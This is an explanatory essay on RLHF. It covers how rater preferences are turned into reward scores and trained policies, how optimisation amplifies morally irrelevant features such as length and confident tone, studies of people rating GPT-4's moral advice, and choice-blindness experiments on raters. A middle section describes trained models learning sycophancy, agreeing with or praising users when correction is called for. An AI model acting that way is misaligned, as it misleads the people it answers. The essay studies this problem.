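# Morally irrelevant features in human preference labels used to train AI models

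## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal, and what should count in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's choices. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these picks, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model until the second model gives its answers high scores. The method is most useful where no program can check an answer, as with tone, clarity, tact and most advice.

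Raters can prefer an answer because it is longer, more confident or more courteous, or because it agrees with the user, even when it is no better than the alternative. A model trained on these choices can learn to produce those features whether or not they improve the answer. A morally irrelevant feature is a property of an answer that, in the case at hand, gives no reason to judge the answer better or worse. The definition depends on the case because a good answer sometimes requires length, courtesy or agreement.

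### One comparison

A participant in PRISM, a project that recorded people's conversations with AI models, asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" The model Flan-T5-XXL replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, uses this pair as its running example.

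The resulting preference label consists of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing one, without the rater's reason for choosing. GPT-4 gave the right name (Zuma left office in 2018), but its answer was also far longer, in full sentences and cautious in tone. A rater who checks facts and a rater who likes long answers would leave the same label.

Instructions to raters narrow this down only a little. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Other people had written the prompts, so the contractors had to guess what the user wanted. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022),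 Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had raters write their own messages and choose between two replies at each turn. They asked for the more helpful and honest reply and told raters that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise left the meaning of "helpful" to the raters' intuition. Raters could mark how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The raters' choices matched the researchers' own only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

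A label also only compares the answers the rater saw. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the chosen answer need only be better than the others shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

Four public datasets supply much of the evidence on what raters reward. HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues describe, has roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million votes. PRISM links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their stated preferences, across 8,011 conversations with 21 models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from five countries, 44% of them with a written explanation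 (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The data behind commercial models is mostly not public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

### From labels to scores

Developers next train a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. To connect numbers with picks they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

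P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks y₁. Dividing through shows that P depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, each answer has an even chance of being picked. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer is picked about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring answer is picked. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual picks most probable.

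In an invented example, two answers are equal in every respect except that one is longer, and the longer one wins 65% of comparisons. The log-odds of it winning are ln(65/35), or about 0.62, so a reward model that fits these labels perfectly will score the longer answer about 0.62 higher.

Bai and colleagues checked how well score gaps predicted raters' picks and found that the reward models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that answers with a predicted 73% chance of winning won about 73% of the time. Even when the fitting works, then, a model reproduces whatever leanings the raters have and merges them into a single score. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what goes into that score: honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the design of the interface.

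### From scores to a trained policy

The language model that developers train against these scores is called the policy. They want it to earn high scores without drifting so far from its starting point that its text degenerates, so they maximise the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this problem:

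π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y to prompt x. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, or reference, gives the same answer. r(x, y) is the score, and β sets the price of drifting, so that a small β permits large changes. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1.

For the two answers in the example, Z(x) cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by exp(0.62/β), which is the same as 65/35 raised to the power 1/β. When β is 0.2, this is (65/35)^5, or about 22. If the starting model wrote the long and short versions equally often, the trained policy writes the long one about 96% of the time.

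| β | Odds of the longer answer multiply by | Share of longer answers, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 488 | 99.8% |

The policy matches the raters' proportions only at β = 1. At lower values, optimisation turns a mild preference into a near-uniform one, because it rewards higher scores rather than matching how often raters preferred each answer. Raters picked the shorter answer a third of the time, but the resulting policy almost never produces it.

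The formula describes an optimal policy, which real training doesn't reach. Bai and colleagues used a β of just 0.001. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds by a number with 269 digits. They thought the penalty had very little effect during most of training, so when they stopped training probably mattered more than β did. But a policy could still learn to favour length before then. Theirs typically stayed below a KL divergence of 100, and moving from an even split to writing the longer version every time adds only ln 2, about 0.69.

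Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-N selection. The model writes N answers, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose again that long and short versions are equally likely and that nothing else distinguishes them. With N at 5, the user gets a short answer only if all five are short, which happens one time in 32. Raters who favoured length 51% of the time would produce the same outcome as raters who favoured it 65% of the time, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. In practice, answers differ in other ways that also affect their scores, so the effect of length is weaker.

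Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the general result behind both cases in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user when correction is called for, but the mathematics applies to any feature. Training makes a feature more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average exponential weight, exp(r/β), than answers without it. The amount of change also depends on how mixed the starting model's answers are. If a model already gives the short version nearly every time, training can't make that version much more common.

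They also show that counting wins can mislead. Under weak optimisation, whether training makes a feature more or less common depends on the average log-odds that the answer with the feature wins, taken over pairs in which only one answer has it. If a feature wins 60% of the time against nine in ten rivals but only 1% of the time against the tenth, it wins 54% of all comparisons. Its average log-odds are still slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09), so training will make it rarer. A tally of how often longer or more flattering answers win is therefore only a rough guide to what a policy will learn.

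Some developers skip the separate reward model and use the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, which fits the policy directly to the labels. This method has the same optimum as training with a reward model, so the policy still learns the labels' bias towards length.

### What makes a feature irrelevant

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short unrelated stories before moral dilemmas. They counted a story as irrelevant if it added no facts that change the moral calculus. Applying this definition still took judgement. For example, they excluded stories about a death in the family because bereavement might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

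The same test works for the properties of an answer. Moral reasons, in a broad sense, concern how an answer affects people, including whether it informs, misleads, protects, endangers, comforts or hurts them. Some properties clearly have no bearing on this, such as the name of the company that made the model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena hides this name until after the vote so that nobody can judge a model by its reputation.

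It is less clear whether most other properties should count, partly because people use them as evidence. For example, an answer that opens with a promise to be completely straight with the user is no truer for it, so its sincere tone is not in itself a reason to prefer it. The tone might still be a sign of honesty, as it sometimes is among people, to the extent that sincerity is hard to fake. But a language model can easily sound sincere, and if raters reward that tone, training will produce it whether or not the content is honest. A rater who gives weight to tone is relying on a correlation between tone and honesty, and whether that is a mistake depends on facts about the model that the rater can't see.

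Length in a safety warning is similar. Someone asks whether bleach can go in a bucket with another cleaner. An answer that names ammonia and acids, mentions the toxic gas and explains what to do after breathing it in is longer than "no", but the extra facts are what make it better. Repeating them would add length and no value. If the person is already coughing, each additional sentence delays the instruction to get into fresh air, so length counts against the answer. Whether length is relevant therefore depends on the case, but once the facts and the reader's time are accounted for, the word count gives no further reason to prefer one answer over another.

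A feature can be irrelevant to one prompt and central to another, and few features are irrelevant everywhere. Courteous phrasing doesn't correct a wrong tax calculation, but it matters in a condolence message, because a blunt reply hurts someone whose mother has died, however accurate it is. Courtesy still doesn't settle what the message should contain. Zhang and colleagues give the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" and imagine one group of users who want a reply that affirms their faith and another group who want a secular one. The difference is relevant to both groups, but they prefer opposite replies.

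A response that agrees with a true claim should get credit for its accuracy, not for the agreement. If a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, the model should agree because the claim is true. Had the user said the opposite, a good answer would have given the same facts and disagreed. Shapira and colleagues make this distinction in their definitions. They measure agreement without regard to accuracy, and count it as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false.

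The choice between bulleted lists and paragraphs is usually a matter of taste. Many readers like lists and others like paragraphs, and a company may reasonably give each what they enjoy. The choice usually has no moral weight because it wrongs nobody, although numbered steps may matter a good deal to someone giving first aid. A policy that learns to use lists from these readers has learned a real preference. The problem arises when raters choose an answer for its lists in a comparison that should have depended on whether the answers were true.

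### Spurious features, and why labels cannot reveal them

Researchers who want to remove a feature from a reward model need a definition they can compute with. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer one. Let R(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and let φ₁ to φₖ be a list of measurable features, such as length, expressed confidence or the number of headings. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

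E(R | x, all the features) = E(R | x, all the features except φᵢ)

where E is an average over some chosen collection of prompts and answers. In words: someone who knows the prompt and every other feature on the list would not change their estimate of the answer's quality on learning its length as well. A feature like this does damage when it nevertheless predicts the labels or the reward.

Being spurious in this sense is close to being morally irrelevant, but not the same. Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which other features are listed and on the dataset. If nobody has listed "number of hazards named", length will stand in for it and won't count as spurious, even though length in itself is no reason to prefer an answer. In a set of spreadsheet questions, courtesy may well count as spurious, and a developer who then removed it everywhere would make condolence messages worse.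 The definition also requires features to vary separately, which they don't always do, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. Lamparth and colleagues accept that partly informative features such as length will tend to be classed as relevant, so the definition errs towards calling too few features spurious.

The larger difficulty is that the definition depends on R, which the data do not contain. Suppose quality is accuracy alone, and raters add 0.62 to longer answers out of habit. Now suppose instead that readers benefit from fuller answers, so quality is accuracy plus 0.62 for length, and raters report this faithfully. Length is spurious in the first case and relevant in the second, but the raters' score is accuracy plus 0.62 for length in both. Every comparison therefore has the same probabilities, the reward model is identical, and collecting more labels would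 not distinguish the two cases. Even the raters' score is not fully determined by the data because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Finding out which property of an answer influenced the rater is a separate, more tractable problem. In the South African example, the winning answer was correct, long and cautious, so the label doesn't show which of these mattered. Researchers can test this with a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer rewritten to differ in a single feature. If raters still pick the longer version, length influences them. Deciding whether it should requires evidence from outside the labels, such as a fact check, an expert's verdict, a test that the code runs, or an argument about what the answer is for. A developer who subtracts length from the reward has made a judgement that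 didn't come from the preference data, and the subtraction may push training towards a feature correlated with length.

### Are raters' preferences the standard?

One objection to this whole inquiry is that RLHF exists to give people what they prefer. On this view, if raters prefer longer answers 65% of the time, that shows what people want, and a researcher who calls it a bias is substituting their own taste for the raters'. Bai and colleagues took a similar view when they declined to define "helpful" and "harmless" and let raters interpret the words themselves. There is also evidence that a liking for length can be a real preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that participants who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and participants who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

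Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labels often fail to reflect genuine preferences, but they agree that someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. They think labels measure preferences tolerably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Comparisons between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one often meet these conditions, but judgements about values often don't, partly because people form their preferences on the spot. Raters may also interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or practical, in which case they are answering different questions.

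The main reply to the objection is that a choice can miss what the chooser would endorse on reflection. Lambert traces this idea to the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as a smoker does who wishes not to want cigarettes. In RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that their raters, though instructed to reward honesty, often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Presumably the raters took a link as a sign that the claim had a source, and didn't click it. A rater who did click would be unlikely to defend the choice. Calling the link irrelevant in that case applies the rater's own standard rather than someone else's taste.

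This reply is strong when raters use a feature as evidence of something else, because they can be wrong about how good the evidence is. They may prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough, confident answers because they seem better informed, and sincere answers because they seem more honest. The reply is much weaker for matters of taste. Someone who likes lists, and still likes them after thinking it over, has made no error. Developers also mostly imagine raters' reflection, and could easily credit raters with whatever second thoughts suit the developers. A claim that raters would withdraw a preference is much more credible when someone has shown them that the feature was poor evidence and asked them again.

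Sometimes reflection will not produce agreement. The believer and the non-believer in the condolence case could think for a week and still want different messages. Neither is swayed by an irrelevant feature, yet a single reward score must favour one of them or settle in between. The labels may not record the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers at a time from each of 21 models, between 60% and 80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none expressing values centred on economic and physical security. Raters who wanted such an answer could only choose among the others.

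## Moral explanations judged by their wording

A rater can look up who the president of South Africa is, but has to judge the reasons in an explanation of why robbery is wrong directly, and fluent wording may make ordinary reasons seem better than they are. Several groups of researchers have asked people to judge moral explanations or advice without saying which came from an AI model and which from a person. People often liked the AI's text at least as much as the person's. The model may have given better reasons, or similar reasons in better prose, and most of these experiments can't show which.

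### Students against GPT-4

In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral reasoning from a person's. A machine could fail this test by being noticeably better than people, so the three added a comparative version in which judges decide whose reasoning is more moral. In 2024, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran a form of both tests on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*.

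The 286 participants, a sample chosen to resemble the US adult population, read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint. The other five only broke a social convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. In each pair, a philosophy student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Participants didn't know this, and when asked who had written the passages, only seven guessed that some of the text came from a machine.

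For each pair of passages, participants answered ten questions, including which passage they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous or trustworthy. They could also answer "no preference". For each question, the researchers counted how many more times each participant chose one side than the other. The median participant favoured GPT-4 by three pairs on intelligence, by two on rationality and agreement, and by one on virtue, trustworthiness, fairness and being a better person. There was no reliable difference on compassion, emotionality or bias. The researchers report a large effect, but that statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants leaned the same way, and the lean itself was modest. For someone who never answered "no preference", a lead of two pairs means choosing GPT-4 six times out of ten.

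The selection of passages favoured the students, because two trained raters picked the best of 68 students' answers, while the researchers kept GPT-4's first reply to each question. Length favoured GPT-4, whose replies were originally much longer than the students'. The researchers imposed a 600-character limit, which reduced GPT-4's average to 405, compared with 324 for the students. They left the remaining gap because they wanted text close to what GPT-4 normally writes, but varied the line spacing to make the gap less visible. They also corrected grammar and deleted phrases such as "in my opinion".

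The robbery pair shows how much the passages still differed. The student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man" and took money from "a hard-working person". GPT-4 called the threat a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", and added that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm". Some of this difference is in moral content. A right not to be threatened explains why the act is wrong even if the robber never fires, whereas the victim's work habits are irrelevant, since robbing an idle man is wrong too. Other differences are only in register, such as when GPT-4 opens a sentence with "Additionally" and writes that the robber's plans contribute to "the negative consequences of his actions". A participant who preferred GPT-4's passage could have been responding to either. Every pair compared a student's reasons and prose with the model's,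 so a larger sample would have measured the preference more precisely without showing what caused it.

GPT-4's lead was larger for the moral wrongs (a median of 0.9 pairs out of five) than for the breaches of convention (0.4). Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its justifications for the moral cases may have been more impartial and nuanced. A formal tone may also suit a discussion of armed robbery better than one of table manners.

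After collecting the ratings, the researchers told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants did better than chance, choosing correctly about 71% of the time on average. When asked how the passages differed, 70% ticked word choice, 70% ticked length, and only 40% ticked the variety of reasons, the option closest to moral content. These answers show that people noticed wording and length, but not that either affected their earlier quality ratings. By then, participants knew that a machine was involved and were explaining how to spot it, and people often have limited insight into their own choices.

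*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the result to style in its title. Its abstract describes the original experiment but gives no figures to support this explanation. Aharoni and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility. They wrote that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because readers use word choice to infer meaning, and they recommended repeating the experiment with more closely matched lengths. The difficulty arises with a phrase like "right to personal autonomy", which gives a reason in formal vocabulary, but not with "Additionally", which gives no reason.

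### Advice in a columnist's format

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, came closer to matching length. They had GPT-4 answer 20 readers' dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave it one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style, asked for three or four long paragraphs in the first person, and adjusted the prompt until the format matched. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343. The 20 columns appeared after the model's training had ended, so his answers to them couldn't have been in its training data.

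Some raters scored one answer at a time for usefulness, from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers and chose the more useful one. None of them was told who had written each answer. The experts were academics and clergy.

| Raters | Appiah's mean score | GPT-4's mean score | Chose GPT-4 when shown both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
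| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The scores hardly differ, and among the choices only the online participants' preference is statistically clear. There were too few experts to show whether they shared it. GPT-4's lead shrank once the lengths matched, but this doesn't show that its lead over the students came from length, because the matched comparison was against Appiah, a much stronger opponent than a first-year philosophy student.

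The prose still differed after the format was matched. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the later journal version, write that the sample reply kept style consistent, allowing them to compare quality alone. But they acknowledge in their limitations that participants judged the advice and its delivery together, and that future work should separate the two. The answers support this more cautious statement. GPT-4 told a man who had hidden a trust fund from his spouse that his secrecy could "amplify into a chasm of mistrust", and applauded him for leaning into his honesty. In the sample, Appiah is drier and more willing to contradict the letter writer.

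According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, Appiah offered two explanations when the researchers wrote to him. He said that the AI was persuasive and that its broad training had given it a "cultural average". The second explanation concerns content, since advice close to what most people already believe will please most raters however it is phrased. Terwiesch and Meincke add that averaging scores across raters penalises controversial advice. An answer that half the raters score 7 and half score 1 averages 4, which is lower than an answer that everyone scores 5, even if the first answer would help some of the people who need advice more.

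Raters also seem to have responded to substance. In a follow-up experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked one group whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI, and showed another group both answers with their sources named. Reading the answers generally made people more willing to choose the AI's advice, but in four of the 20 dilemmas it made them less willing. The researchers noticed that in those four, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answers were abstract.

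A third group in the same experiment read both answers without being told the sources. They chose GPT-4's answer 53.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% in the group that was told. Both groups read identical texts, so the label alone changed the rate by about seven percentage points. This is the cleanest comparison in any of these studies, but it measures only the effect of naming the source and doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of content.

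*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from the ethicist Appiah with advice from GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and put GPT-4o ahead on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, and level with Appiah on nuance. In a previous experiment by the same team, people rated an earlier GPT model's moral explanations above those of ordinary Americans, though by small margins.

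Some researchers think models get such ratings because of their reasoning. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models reason about morality far better than the average person because they have learned from far more books and social situations than anyone could. He may be right, but ratings of complete answers can't establish this by themselves. Better advice would produce a lead on nearly every scale, but so would a generally good impression that carried over from one question to the next. Meincke and colleagues also note that GPT-4o's training data may overlap in time with some of the columns, so the model could have been trained on some of Appiah's answers before its own were compared with them.

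### Rewriting the AI's explanations

A direct test would keep the reasons and change the wording, as in the counterfactual pairs described earlier. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) attempted this in *A moral Turing test*, using two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Thirty people and both versions answered 60 dilemmas with a yes or no and a short justification. New participants, who knew some answers came from AI, read the answers one at a time, guessed the source of each, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

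On everyday questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, participants agreed more with the human answers. On dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the AI's. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the earlier version's justifications in simple language, using under 120 characters and an occasional spelling mistake, without changing their meaning. When 77 new participants read the rewritten set, the AI had no advantage on the direct-harm dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgement seems.

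The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The earlier version's advantage wasn't statistically significant even before the rewriting. The later version had a clear advantage, but the researchers didn't rewrite its text. That version was also less willing than the human respondents to endorse direct harm, and participants often rejected sacrificing one person to save several. Agreement with the verdict made up half of the agreement score, so the later version could have scored higher just by giving the more popular verdict.

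The rewriting probably also changed some of the content. Cutting GPT-4's robbery passage to 120 characters and avoiding abstract concepts would mean dropping either the victim's rights or the cycle of addiction. In the original texts, length and typing errors affected whether participants thought an author was human but didn't predict whether they agreed. The words "lives" and "save" did predict disagreement, and "murder" predicted agreement, probably because these words indicate which side a justification takes. On balance, this experiment supports content more than wording as the explanation for participants' agreement.

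Participants also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, but they may have suspected an AI because they disliked the answer. The Wharton experiment is better evidence that authorship affects judgement, because the researchers decided at random who saw the labels.

Researchers could run a fuller test with Aharoni and colleagues' passages by rewriting the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's style. Independent readers would confirm that no reason had been lost or added. If the student's reasons then did better, wording would have affected the ratings. If raters still preferred GPT-4's reasons in the plainer style, content would have mattered too. Raters would not always be wrong to respond to wording, since explanations are meant to be understood and clearer wording helps.

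### From ratings to training labels

The researchers didn't train a model on these answers, but choosing the more useful of two pieces of advice is the same task that produces a preference label. A reward model fitted to the online participants' choices in the Wharton study would on average score GPT-4's answers about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 311/206) higher than Appiah's. The labels wouldn't show whether the difference came from the advice or the prose. Garcia and colleagues' simple classifier, trained on word frequencies, could use words like "appropriate" and "additionally" to recognise AI text, and a reward model could reward the same words if people usually preferred AI text.

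The Wharton results also show that a preference too small to appear in separate scores can still matter in training. The average scores were almost equal, but with so few raters the true difference could have been anywhere from a quarter of a point in Appiah's favour to half a point in GPT-4's. Side-by-side choices, which RLHF normally relies on, showed a slight preference that the scores had not, and training can amplify it.

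The comparison has limits. In most preference datasets both answers come from AI models, so a rater has no reason to mark one down for being machine-written. Two answers from the same model also tend to differ less in style than a student's paragraph and GPT-4's, so wording is less able to decide which one the rater prefers. GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback, and Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that its strong ratings may be a direct result of training for agreeableness. The participants may therefore have been judging prose that earlier raters' preferences had helped shape. Comparing GPT-4 with a model that had never had such training, as Terwiesch and Meincke propose, would show how much of its appeal came from that training.

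GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, so these studies are a poor guide to the moral advice current models give, but they are more useful as evidence of how readers judge moral explanations. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people who find a model virtuous and trustworthy will accept bad guidance from it uncritically. Their experiment couldn't test this, because it never compared a polished explanation with poor reasons to a clumsy one with good reasons. A developer relying on raters to teach a model moral judgement would need to know how often raters choose the polished explanation in such a comparison.

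## What raters say and what moved their choice

A developer could ask raters whether they chose an answer for its reasoning or its polish. Researchers have used raters' written explanations in Community Alignment to check features that software found in the same data. But the reason a rater gives may not be what caused the choice. The rater may have come up with it afterwards by looking for something to praise in the chosen answer.

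### Reasons found after the choice

In an experiment presented as a consumer survey, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson used results like this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) to argue that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements.

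In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which people make moral judgements quickly and automatically and use conscious reasoning mostly to justify them afterwards. If he is right, a rater comparing replies to a moral dilemma could favour one immediately and only then find a principle in it to cite.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may truthfully report that one pair looked better without knowing that its position made it look better. Likewise, a rater who says that a long answer seemed thorough may be describing a real impression without knowing what caused it.

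Other evidence suggests that people often know quite well how they choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants choose 100 times between two homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less well. Participants therefore seem to have known more than they could have inferred from their choices alone. Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44, although *Parental rights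 or parental wrongs* reports that earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

The conditions made introspection fairly easy, though. Participants saw the attributes listed on the screen, and the researchers told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute. Raters comparing two pieces of prose aren't given a list of attributes such as length and confident tone. People may report accurately on features they deliberately weigh, but much less accurately on those that influence their overall impression.

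### Explaining an answer they had not chosen

In 2005, psychologists asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. People objected to only 13% of the swaps. In the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect known as choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for this effect in preference labelling.

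Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and clicked on the better one. On some trials, they were then shown a single answer, described as the one they had selected, and asked to justify it. Four times per person, or 200 times in all, it was actually the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed this out only 18 times, so by Wu's measure 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

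The other 182 justifications were of three kinds. In 69, which Wu calls recall, participants described the answer they had originally chosen. One praised its detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which the answer on the screen lacked. In 42, which Wu calls accepted, they described the substitute, for example by praising a list of steps that their own choice didn't have. The remaining 71 were generic, such as "Good response. I like it", and could have referred to either answer.

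In one accepted case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. This doesn't explain the name, and the sun isn't in the night sky. The participant nevertheless called the information "specific and accurate" and cited the line about brightness. That line appeared only in the rejected answer, so it can't be why they chose the other one.

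Wu found that the justifications people gave after undetected swaps were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing, so a developer reading them would have had trouble spotting the invented ones. But the 91% figure overstates how often people invented reasons. Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the substitute, and more than a third drew on the original, which suggests that those participants still remembered what they had liked. AI models first sorted the justifications, and Wu then checked the results by hand.

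Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs and showed each person the wrong one eight times. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When they later saw all the pairs again, they identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. On average, their pupils widened during unreported swaps, which can be a sign of surprise. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for those pictures anyway.

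Wu's participants may have noticed fewer swaps because short answers about Lucifer may be harder to remember than photographs. But nine of them who had reported no swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people don't know their own preferences, and better evidence that people will give a reason when asked for one on a form, whether or not they believe it.

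### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu swapped the answers after participants had clicked, so the swap didn't affect their original labels. Ordinary labelling platforms don't swap answers, and the 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels. Wu's evidence that the labels themselves are unreliable is less direct. Participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

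To test how much unreliable labels matter, Wu reversed some of the labels on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models on the result. The reward models were based on DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Wu tracked their pairwise accuracy, which is how often a reward model scores the rater's choice higher, and their reward margin, which is how much higher it scores that choice on average. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved DeBERTa's margin, and reversing about 33% halved Gemma's. Accuracy barely changed at first. With 10% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

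Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing fewer than half the labels at random shrinks the score gap between two answers but, in expectation, doesn't change which one scores higher. Suppose one answer wins 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, it wins 0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 65%, and the gap shrinks to 0.63. Accuracy stays the same because the same answer still scores higher.

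A smaller gap does little harm if the order stays the same. Best-of-N selection uses only the order, and a developer training a policy could lower β to compensate. Changes in the order are more serious, and many of them do not show up in accuracy either.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs where the preferred answer changed | Pearson correlation between score and length |
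|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

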